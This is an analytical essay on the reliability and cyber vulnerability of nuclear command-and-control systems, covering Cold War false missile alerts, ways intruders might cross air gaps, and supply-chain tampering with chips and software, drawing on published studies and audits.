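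In June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications computer caused a false missile alert, although the sensors were working properly. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense memo to Carter, shows that the fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen displayed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took any alert action. At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their bombers and start the engines. No other command post showed an attack at that point.

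Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Soon it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. NORAD's screen stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by a route that bypassed the faulty part.

Hart and Goldwater found that toward the end of the alert, every command post believed the data were false, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But under standing procedure, such a conference put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to take off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

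NORAD then installed a software trap to detect the error if it recurred. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred, the trap failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Until then, SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data.

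NORAD also added a stronger error check called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from each message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. In a simplified example where the check number is the sum of the digits, the message 000 travels with a check number of 0. If a faulty part changes the message to 200, the digits add up to 2, not 0, and the receiver rejects it. This works only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part, because otherwise the check number will match the false message.

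The chip explanation is well supported but incomplete. According to the National Security Archive's records, Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

Sources also confuse these two alarms. In an account by Robert Gates, a former CIA director and secretary of defense, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account uses that date. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also uses it in the version published by Inter Press Service, but the version on the Arms Control Association's site dates the call to 3 June 1980.

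The June date looks more likely. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* places the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning, whereas the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The number 2,200 also fits the faulty chip, which produced only 2s and zeros. Both points are circumstantial, and Gates may have merged two events into one story.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. At a warning center south of Moscow, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground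 radars had picked up nothing. There is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces raised their alert level.

Investigators reportedly concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes, and engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit. The story depends mainly on Petrov's interviews and the recollections of his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, because the Soviet records remain closed. Both men were in a position to know, but historians have no Soviet equivalent of the Hart and Goldwater inquiry against which to check their accounts.

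### What failed together, and what exposed the error

| Case | Kind of failure | Part in common | How people recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Lost link | One relay station | A bomber crew reached Thule by radio |
| March 1967 | Lost link between crew and missiles | Probably wiring or equipment serving all ten silos | The crew saw the missiles shut down |
| November 1979 | Test data | NORAD's computer, which fed four command posts | Direct sensor data showed no attack |
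| June 1980 | False data | One communications computer | Direct sensor data, and screens that disagreed |
| September 1983 | False data | One satellite warning system | Petrov's judgment, then silence from the radars |

Echo Flight fits the first category loosely, because the missiles shut down but the crew could still see their status. It is also the only one of the five in which nobody needed a second source, because the report was true.

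In the other four cases, people checked the suspect information against information that had not passed through the faulty part. This mattered much more than how many command posts received the warning. In 1979, four posts displayed the same attack, but all were showing copies of one error, so the direct lines from the sensors were more useful than the extra screens.

### Normal accidents, or a system that worked?

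The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will keep producing serious accidents however carefully people run them. These accidents are likely because the systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another quickly and leaves little time to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

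According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan sees the false warnings as symptoms of deeper flaws in the design of the command system. Defense officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, which let them fix a part and keep believing that the whole system was foolproof.

Safeguards can also add to the danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 near Thule partly so its crew could check on the radar station there if its communication lines failed, as they had in 1961. In January 1968, a bomber on that mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had done so near the radar station, Strategic Air Command would have lost both the station and the aircraft meant to report on it, and this would have looked very much like an attack.

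Those who consider the false alarms less dangerous point to their outcomes. Brown concluded in November 1979 that the system corrects errors before they can cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Peter Huessy, a defense consultant who supports the land-based missile force, uses their inquiry in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* (Huessy) to argue that critics greatly exaggerate the near misses. PBS's review adds that warning systems have also reassured leaders in several crises that no attack was under way.

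That is a strong reply to the claim that a faulty chip nearly started a war. SAC's crews started their engines, but the chip could not send them anywhere, and nobody had woken the president. However, official judgments varied more than Huessy suggests. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown called the system fundamentally sound in November 1979, but by June 1980 the repeated failures had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers, and he called the situation "very serious".

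A run of successes proves less than it seems to. Suppose that each serious false alarm has the same probability, *q*, of slipping past every check, and that the alarms are unrelated. The chance that people catch all *n* of them is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* were 0.45, a value invented for illustration, the checks would fail almost half the time, but the chance of catching five alarms out of five would still be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. Five successes therefore cannot quite rule out a system that bad. The record is much longer if it includes the 147 conferences held about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980. Even with a *q* of 0.02, the chance of handling all 147 correctly would be only about 5 percent. But most of them were probably easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of how the staff would handle a convincing false attack in the middle of a crisis.

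Sagan worries that a false alarm might arrive during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, when officers would be more likely to believe it. On the night of 14 March 1980, a Soviet test launch of submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands set off a threat assessment conference because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness and that the president's flying command post began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

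The chip began to fail ten weeks later. If it had failed on the same night, officers would have seen hundreds of false missiles on their screens while the sensors were tracking some real ones. They would probably still have recognized the false alarm, because the numbers made no sense and the real missiles soon came down. But officers would not have had the most useful evidence from June, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

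Petrov made the right decision at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War, which counts against the idea that the checks work only when everyone is calm. His case also shows how much could depend on one officer's opinion of his equipment.

Both sides tend to neglect the risk that a warning system will miss a real attack, and these incidents never tested whether it would. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed the false data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a genuine one.

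The record supports Sagan's claim that errors recur in forms the last repair did not anticipate. In March 1980, test data entered the system as real data after Brown had said this could not happen again, and the software trap missed the fault it was built to catch. The further claim that one of these errors could have led to nuclear use depends on how people would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought the danger grew in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include an option to launch while under attack.

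### Why there is no failure rate

No failure rate can be calculated for nuclear command networks, because there is no count of failures and no measure of the time or activity in which they happened. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false information caused by its computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen could say only that it might happen two or three times a year.

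The known cases do not give a reliable rate of false warnings. Between November 1979 and June 1980, test data or equipment faults produced at least six: one in November, two in March, one in May and two in June. That is about ten a year. But three of the six came from the same chip, and the last of those three occurred while engineers were trying to make the chip fail. Counting only separate equipment faults leaves one in seven months, or fewer than two a year. Both rates also come from a period that people chose to study because so much had gone wrong in it.

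Official lists of false alarms disagree. GAO listed 6 June 1980 as an occasion for a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level. Hart and Goldwater also left the date off their list. GAO dated the Mount Hebo false alarm to October 1979 on one page and March 1980 on the next. Borning (1987), a computer scientist's study of such failures, says a June alert was canceled after three minutes and 12 seconds, whereas Brown says SAC's alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes. The shorter time may run only until crews were ordered to shut down their engines, since they stayed in their aircraft afterwards.

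Some incidents stay secret for decades. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" about the 1980 failures but would make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of the six-second alarm on 28 May until the National Security Archive published his memo in 2012. Odom's description of the Mount Hebo alarm as "chilling" became public only with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In the Soviet case, Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log during the alarm.

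Fewer failures are documented after 1983, but this does not mean the systems became safer. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, says that false events were still occurring and that the central command post still lacked an uninterruptible power supply. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued without triggering alerts. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, but analysts still disagree about how seriously the Russians took it.

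The known cases reflect which countries released records or had witnesses who talked. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published almost nothing comparable about their nuclear command networks, and Britain and France have published very little. Even a complete count of failures from 1980 would be of little use in judging today's systems, because NORAD was already planning to replace the computers that failed.

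## How could an intruder reach a network that is kept off the internet?

The failures between 1961 and 2010 were all accidents, as far as anyone has shown. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Futter (2016) quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's view that if something can happen by accident, someone could often make it happen on purpose. But an intruder, unlike a faulty chip, first has to get into the system, usually without using the internet.

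### What an air gap stops

An air gap is the absence of any direct connection between a system and outside networks. Futter thinks nuclear command systems almost certainly have one, and it keeps out most ordinary attacks. Futter cites an estimate of up to ten million attacks a day on the American national security establishment, most of them by automated programs that scan the internet for weaknesses. These programs cannot find a computer that is not on the internet. An air gap also makes an attack hard to control, because the intruder cannot log in from abroad, see what went wrong and try again.

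Technicians still have to bring new software, test equipment and spare parts to an isolated system, and any of these may carry malicious code. An air gap does not protect against a disloyal employee or a power cut. A nuclear network also cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive signals from satellites and send orders by radio to submarines and aircraft.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, showed that an attacker can reach computers kept off the internet. Futter writes that an employee probably brought it in unknowingly, on an infected USB drive or something similar. Investigators are less sure of this than popular accounts suggest, and Futter notes that a deceptive email remains possible because nobody has found the program that installed Stuxnet. The software first interfered with the valves that control the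 flow of uranium gas into the centrifuges, and later with the devices that regulate the centrifuges' speed. One of its designers told the journalist David Sanger that the Iranians were meant to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

Air gaps have failed in the United States too. According to Futter, an infected USB stick left in a car park in 2008 led to a breach of classified American networks. The malware on the stick, reportedly Russian, contained a beacon for sending out stolen data in bulk.

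*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a Chatham House study (Unal and Lewis, 2018), adds two laboratory demonstrations. In 2014 researchers used radio signals and a mobile phone to connect to an isolated network, and in 2016 others extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans. Unal and Lewis conclude that states should stop relying on air gaps and add further layers of security. This is sound advice, but isolation is still useful because it stops attackers who have only an internet connection. It does much less against those who can get at a person, a spare part or a radio receiver, and these are mostly governments.

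### Ways across the gap

Unal and Lewis list 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system that might be open to attack, including weather data and the links between command centers. An intruder could reach these areas through a few kinds of routes.

Maintenance is the most obvious route, because it requires someone to open up the system. The 2010 outage at F.E. Warren began after an authorized worker replaced a circuit card. A submarine may be isolated under water, but Unal and Lewis say that digital equipment used to repair or test it in dock could introduce malicious code. *Hacking UK Trident*, a study by the British-American think tank BASIC, names manufacture, mid-life refits and software updates as occasions for planting code in Britain's missile submarines. An intruder could also tamper with parts before delivery.

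Insiders may help an intruder deliberately or by mistake. An employee may have unknowingly carried Stuxnet into Natanz, for example. A willing insider is more dangerous because they can also supply passwords and explain how the staff will react when something goes wrong.

An intruder could get in through a radio link, because a receiver has to accept signals from outside. The crudest attack is jamming, which drowns out the real signal. A subtler one feeds the receiver false information. Israeli aircraft that bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007 reportedly used a program called Suter to enter Syria's air defense network, view its radar data and take control of the radars. Futter writes that how the program worked is still unclear, though someone may have beamed code into a radar from above. Syria's radars were part of a conventional air defense system, but a missile warning radar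 also relies on signals received through its antenna.

Nuclear forces also depend on civilian electricity and telephone services, which defense officials do not control. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how attackers who struck Ukraine's power grid in 2015 also flooded the power company's customer telephone lines so that people could not report the blackout. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, someone cut the power to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stores nuclear bombs. This shows how a base can lose an essential service during a crisis, although the cause was not a cyber attack.

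The last group consists of support systems with outside connections, such as laboratories, contractors' offices, and weather and navigation services. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. Bruce Blair's disputed claim about internet connections at Minuteman silos would also belong in this group. Unal and Lewis attribute that claim to a report by the Obama administration, but they cite Blair's own newspaper essay, so their account is not a second source.

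No public study matches each of these routes to a result, so the pairings below are inferences.

| Route | Most plausible result | Main obstacle to doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance equipment | Lost communication or false data | The intruder can rarely watch or correct the code once it is inside |
| Insiders | Spying or lost communication | No one person holds all the keys and codes |
| Radio links | Lost communication, less often false data | Orders carry authentication codes |
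| Shared power and telephone services | Lost communication | Cutting a line does not let anyone forge a message on it |
| Connected support systems | Spying, or false data about weather, position or targets | These systems do not issue launch orders |

### Why a false order is the hardest to achieve

Futter divides attacks into "disabling" ones, which stop weapons or links from working, and "enabling" ones, which help cause a launch or an explosion. A disabling attack threatens the "always" requirement, and an enabling attack threatens the "never" requirement.

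Spying requires the least of an intruder, who only has to copy something and get it out, and it is by far the best documented. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an American systems administrator, discovered that Markus Hess, a German hacker working for the KGB, had entered numerous research and military computers in search of nuclear and missile defense secrets. In 2011 someone targeted contractors for Britain's Trident submarines with a data-stealing program. The intruders in these cases stole from laboratories and companies connected with the weapons, and did not need to enter a launch network. Futter considers espionage by far the biggest challenge that the cyber age poses to nuclear forces.

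Spare links make nuclear communications harder to cut, but an intruder who tries does not have to imitate anyone or understand the messages. If the links share a part, breaking that part may be enough, as the loose circuit card at F.E. Warren Air Force Base showed.

False data must also be believable. To fake a missile attack, an intruder would have to deceive both satellites and radars, or alter their reports where the two streams meet, as the faulty chip did by chance in June 1980. The intruder would also have to corrupt the direct sensor data, which exposed the 1980 error, or strike when nobody had time to check it.

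A false launch order would have to carry the same authentication and unlock codes as a real one, and for Minuteman missiles it would have to convince at least two crews. The intruder cannot practice sending a false order on the real system, and one mistake could alert the defenders.

An intruder might try to bypass the crews. In his essay, reprinted by Gulf News, Blair wrote that Minuteman missiles fire as soon as they receive a short stream of computer code and are "indifferent about the code's source". He also asked whether hackers could exploit the tens of thousands of miles of buried cable, or the backup antennas that receive launch commands from aircraft. The missile still has to check what a command contains, however, so the intruder would need the unlock codes as well as a way into the cable.

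Invented figures show how far apart these tasks are. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting past any one barrier. A spy who can try 20 separate laboratories and contractors needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If someone has a one in ten chance of defeating each of five launch safeguards, the chance of defeating all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. This assumes that the safeguards are independent, which an insider might undermine. If one recruit could defeat three of the five, and finding that recruit counted as a single barrier with the same one in ten chance, the overall chance would rise a hundredfold to 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Codes and keys therefore offer much less protection if the same person can get at several of them.

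### Four scenarios

In 2016, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, set up a study group of former officials, military leaders and other experts. The following June, the group examined four scenarios that Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call plausible and representative of the most serious threats.

In the first scenario, American warning screens show a mass missile attack in the middle of the night, during a crisis with Russia. The president knows that hackers might have faked it but has no time to find out. In the second, Russian commanders see an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and try to reach their American counterparts, but the lines are down. In the third, an adversary has hidden malicious code in a weapon's components. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that even a false claim to have planted such code could undermine confidence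 in the weapons if people believed it. In the fourth, the security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear weapons, and weeks later at least one weapon turns out to be missing.

None of the four scenarios is a hacker launching a missile. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention a forged launch order under the fourth. They judge it less credible than the others but warn that the risk may grow.

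The paper relies heavily on accidents to show that the first two scenarios could happen: the 1980 chip failure, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the outage at Warren. It says a cyber attack "could have done the same" at Warren, but does not explain how an attacker would have reached the computer. The accidents are good evidence that such failures are possible and that they confuse people, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could cause one, let alone at a chosen moment.

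### How hard would it be?

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the work an attacker would have to do, which the scenarios leave out. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, accepts that nuclear command networks have many weaknesses. But he argues that the difficulty of getting into one remotely, and then controlling it without being discovered, "cannot be overstated".

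An attacker would first need long reconnaissance and specialists who understood the enemy's particular equipment. Almost every cyber operation has to be custom-made for its target, whereas engineers can test a warhead on an instrumented range or simulate it on a computer. Commanders would want a rehearsal before relying on the operation. The attacker would also have to predict how the enemy's personnel would behave when their equipment failed, since they might switch to something else. Once inside, the attacker would need a channel for sending the code new instructions and learning whether it was working, and separate intelligence on whether anyone had noticed. Lindsay considers this difficult even for the CIA and the National Security Agency.

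An intrusion that worked in peacetime might also fail once a war begins. Fighting damages some systems, and the defender switches others to modes it has held in reserve.

Stuxnet is evidence both for and against Lindsay's case. It crossed an air gap and broke machinery, but it took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence. Its target was also a factory for making nuclear fuel, and Lindsay expects an operational nuclear force to be harder to attack.

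Lindsay disagrees most clearly with Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative about who the intruder might be. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a faked missile attack would most plausibly come from a non-state group or some other third party. They suggest that a government planning a nuclear strike would be more likely to blind the other side's warning system than to set it off. Lindsay thinks non-state groups are unlikely to have much capability against nuclear networks. He thinks the most likely intruders are other nuclear powers, which have the skill and could fall back on their own weapons if the operation failed.

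Both arguments seem right, and together they make the faked attack less likely than either suggests alone. The groups that might want to start a war between two other countries mostly lack the means, and the governments with the means would be among the first to suffer. Such groups could still hire or steal the skills they lack. Unal and Lewis, who also regard states as the biggest threat, worry about growing cooperation between hackers and organized crime.

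Lindsay's argument is more convincing about secret control than about simple disruption. Someone who only wants a link to fail at a bad moment does not need to manage the intrusion for years or hide it afterwards.

### What has actually happened

In the best-known case of a weakness in an American launch system, Blair wrote that the Pentagon discovered a gap in the electronic defenses of a naval radio transmitter in Maine in the mid-1990s. Outside hackers could have used the gap to take control of the transmitter, which sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. According to Blair, the Navy was so alarmed that it told submarine crews not to accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. This check could also delay a genuine order.

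Blair described a vulnerability and did not claim that anyone had exploited it. An intruder who controlled the transmitter could have blocked real orders, but would still have needed valid codes to send a false one. The new requirement for a second source would not help against a blocked message, so the Navy must have been worried about a forged one and doubted that codes alone would stop it. This inference depends on Blair's account, which he based on interviews with unnamed military officials.

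Unal and Lewis describe a similar Navy rule, but in their version a submarine that receives an unexpected order has to surface to validate it. They give no source, and they may have adapted Blair's account, since they cite his essay elsewhere. Their version therefore adds little support to his.

Futter cites a claim that hackers had tried to compromise the extremely low frequency system that the Navy once used to send launch approval to submerged submarines. This system was separate from the Maine transmitter and so slow that it sent only three-letter codes. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), which draws on Douglas Waller's book about a Trident submarine, these codes did not seem to be launch authorizations and often told the submarine to come nearer the surface for a longer message. A hacker who took over the system could have called a submarine toward the surface, but probably could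 not have ordered it to fire.

Firmer evidence that radio can carry a cyber attack into military equipment comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tests weapons under realistic conditions. The office reported in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, part of its annual report for fiscal year 2023, that "relatively simple" attacks of this kind had caused critical mission disruptions that year. The attacker hides malicious data in a radio transmission, and the target's own receiver takes it in. The testers had gathered two years of data on transponders that help forces tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and had developed ways to reproduce the effects safely on aircraft in flight during exercises. DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, reported that both the US military and its adversaries want to use such operations more.

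This official finding shows that hackers can reach equipment that has no internet connection. It does not establish that nuclear links are vulnerable in the same way. DOT&E did not say that the disrupted missions involved nuclear command, which it discussed in a separate passage. Being able to disrupt a mission also does not mean an attacker could forge an encrypted order.

The United States has reportedly carried out such operations as well as prepared for them. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that the United States had conducted a secret cyber and electronic campaign to defeat North Korea's missiles "left of launch", meaning before they leave the ground. Unal and Lewis say that the United States reportedly infiltrated parts of the missile systems and caused tests to fail. Lindsay writes only that it "may have" manipulated data inside the systems.

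The campaign's effect is hard to measure because new missiles often fail on their own, and an outsider who sees one explode cannot tell sabotage from a bad weld. Analysts would need to know how many tests would have failed anyway, which nobody outside North Korea can know with confidence. The campaign did not stop the program, since North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017. Futter also cites a 2015 press report that the United States had tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear program with an attack like Stuxnet and failed. If the report is correct, the United States was unable to repeat Stuxnet even though Lindsay ranks it far ahead of all other countries in cyber intelligence.

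Interfering with a test missile would be different from entering the network that carries a government's launch orders. Investigators found foreign parts in the wreckage of a 2012 North Korean rocket, and Unal and Lewis infer from this that the country's missiles are open to infiltration. Such parts would offer a way into the missile, but not necessarily into the command system.

### No confirmed break-in

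Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in September 2018 that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyber attack on a nuclear weapons system, a term they use to include warning, planning and communications. None of the cases above is a publicly confirmed intrusion into an operational launch network. The transmitter in Maine had a weakness that no one is known to have used, the 2023 attacks were authorized tests, and the reported operations against North Korea targeted missiles and remain unconfirmed. The 2008 breach was real, but it has no known connection to launch systems.

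The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that these networks are hard to enter. A government that found an intruder would have good reason to keep quiet, and Futter notes that national security organizations are extremely reluctant to admit a breach. The intruder would keep quiet too because, as Lindsay explains, revealing access allows the other side to close it. Some intrusions may also go unnoticed for years. General Robert Kehler, while he led US Strategic Command, said he was confident that American nuclear command systems had no significant vulnerability that worried him, but he also said in another interview that "we don't know what we don't know."

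## Can the parts and software be trusted?

An air gap does not stop malicious code that arrives inside a new part. A supply-chain attack is tampering with hardware, software or services before they reach the user. It requires an adversary with a plan, whereas counterfeit parts, a more common problem, are sold for money and are dangerous because they may break. A tampered part works normally until someone wants it to fail. Tampering with a software update is similar, except that one altered file can reach thousands of customers within weeks. Chinese-made equipment near American missile bases is a separate worry, because it is outside the nuclear network and could only intercept or jam its signals.

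### From the design to the repair shop

The DoD Inspector General (2020), the Pentagon's internal auditor, defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or add an unwanted function at any point from design to maintenance. A chip for a warning satellite might pass through a dozen companies. Designers describe the circuit in code, often using ready-made blocks from other firms. A chip factory, called a foundry, prints the circuit onto silicon through patterned plates called masks. Other companies seal the chip in its package and mount it on a board. Programmers load the software, and a carrier delivers the finished unit. If the chip goes into ground equipment instead, technicians may still be repairing that equipment 30 years later.

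| Step | What an adversary could alter | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuit, or a block that came from another firm | Vetting of designers, review by a second team |
| Manufacture | The masks | An accredited foundry, comparison of samples with the design |
| Assembly | The choice of parts on the board | Inspection, X-rays, purchase records |
| Software loading | The program, before its maker approves it | Code review, a digital signature |
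| Delivery | The whole part, by swapping it | Approved distributors, seals, tests on arrival |
| Repair | Spare parts or test equipment | The same tests as for new parts, control of tools |

Most of these checks compare a product with what the previous step supplied. A part made accurately from an altered design will therefore pass inspection, as will altered software installed exactly as instructed.

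Nobody can check every part this thoroughly, so Pentagon rules from 2012 require program managers to identify the components whose compromise would make the mission fail completely or seriously impair it. They then ask intelligence analysts to assess the suppliers of those components, while less critical components get no priority.

The House Armed Services Committee doubted that this was enough. It complained in 2016 that the Pentagon seemed to have very little real data about some critical supply chains. The Pentagon relied on assurances from its main contractors, which often relied in turn on their subcontractors. The committee asked whether the services could identify the developers of critical software and chip designs by name and nationality. The DoD Inspector General answered that question for the Trident submarine missile in 2020, but the answer is redacted.

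### Fakes, and what a test can catch

The best-known evidence on counterfeit parts is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). Investigators counted 1,800 cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. They looked for the origin of the parts in only 100 of those cases, and China was the source of 70 percent, according to AIN's aviation trade report *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) gives the 70 percent without mentioning the sample, so the figure appears to cover all million parts.

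Reuters (2012) listed some of the equipment affected: the C-130J cargo plane, assemblies for special operations helicopters and the Navy's Poseidon surveillance plane. Nextgov added the mission computers of THAAD, a missile defense system. None of these is a nuclear command system, and the inquiry was about counterfeiting, not sabotage. But it showed that parts of unknown origin were getting past military buyers in large numbers. A saboteur could try the same route but would have a harder job, because the chip would have to work as well as look genuine.

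Investigators for GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) bought 16 supposedly military-grade parts through internet sales platforms, and none was legitimate. Some vendors supplied parts with part numbers that didn't belong to any authentic product. A law signed in December 2011 required the Pentagon to develop ways to trace and test its parts.

Testing detects counterfeits fairly well because the examiner knows what the genuine part should look like and do. Worn markings, the wrong materials or a chip that fails when hot can reveal a fake. A deliberately altered chip may pass all these tests because it does everything the genuine one does, but also does something extra when it receives a signal.

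Ordinary testing would probably miss that extra function. Suppose, for example, that the hidden circuit responds only to one particular 64-digit binary number. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

The alternative is to look at the circuit itself. Eduardo Rojas, who leads a radio laboratory at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told CNN that to prove a device had secret capabilities, experts would have to strip it down to the semiconductor and reverse engineer the design. This is slow and generally destroys the chip, so buyers can examine only a sample and must infer that the rest are the same.

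How much a sample reveals depends on how many chips the adversary altered. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten chips in a batch of 1,000 are bad and examiners destroy 50. Each bad chip has a 95 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The examiners would miss the problem six times in ten. If the adversary had altered the design, all 1,000 chips would be bad, and examining one would be enough to find the problem, provided that the examiners had a trustworthy copy of the original design for comparison.

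### Trusted foundries

Because inspecting a finished chip reveals so little, the Pentagon also tries to control who makes it. It set up its trusted-foundry program in 2004 around a contract with IBM, which then had its own chip plants in the United States. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, now accredits companies to design, manufacture, package and test sensitive chips. The program mainly covers chips designed specially for military use, but most chips in military equipment are ordinary commercial products.

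The military cannot easily avoid commercial suppliers because it buys so little, roughly 1 percent of the world's chips. Designing a chip and making its masks costs about the same however many copies the factory makes. A hypothetical cost of $30 million would add $10,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 3,000 but only $1 in a run of 30 million. A small customer also has little influence over what a foundry does. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned, and the Pentagon had to work out how to keep its trusted source.

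Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that secure foundries produce many key components of nuclear weapons, but that it is not safe to assume NC3 has the same protection. Their example is someone tampering with the infrared sensors that detect missile launches. They also quote a warning about the growing use of foreign suppliers for weapon components from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains American warheads.

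An official audit found weak controls in at least one part of the warning network. In August 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Air Force Space Command had not carried out the required controls and oversight for the Space Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect missile launches (Petersen, 2018, *DoD Supply Chain Risk Mgmt Policy 'Not Fully Implemented' for SBIRS*). In a later summary, the inspector general said the command had not thoroughly analyzed which components were critical and had not required custom chips to come from accredited suppliers. A 2017 audit of the main American missile defense system found that its managers did not know who supplied all of its critical components.

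The most relevant audit is classified. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Nuclear Command and Control System Supply Chain* (2018) announced a review of whether the Pentagon had reduced the risk of an adversary sabotaging critical hardware, software or firmware. The auditors finished in March 2020, but the public page for the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Supply Chain Risk Management Program* (2020) gives only the report's title and date and states that it is classified.

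The Trident audit, from the same series, is public but heavily censored. One uncensored finding is that the 2012 rules did not require managers to analyze critical parts in systems already in service. The Trident II missile had been at sea since 1990, with a planned life of 25 years, and the Navy now expects it to serve until 2040. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the requirements for older systems. Two of the auditors' six recommendations were still unresolved when the report came out.

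### Software from a trusted source

Software makers attach a digital signature to their updates, which lets customers verify that a file came from the maker and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature offers no protection if an intruder changes the program before the maker signs it.

This happened to SolarWinds, a Texas company, in 2020. Hackers hid malicious code in Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Gizmodo reported that the malware was part of several versions of the product, which customers downloaded from SolarWinds. The customers at risk were those who followed the usual advice to update promptly. Up to 18,000 organizations installed the malware, though the hackers explored far fewer of their networks. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

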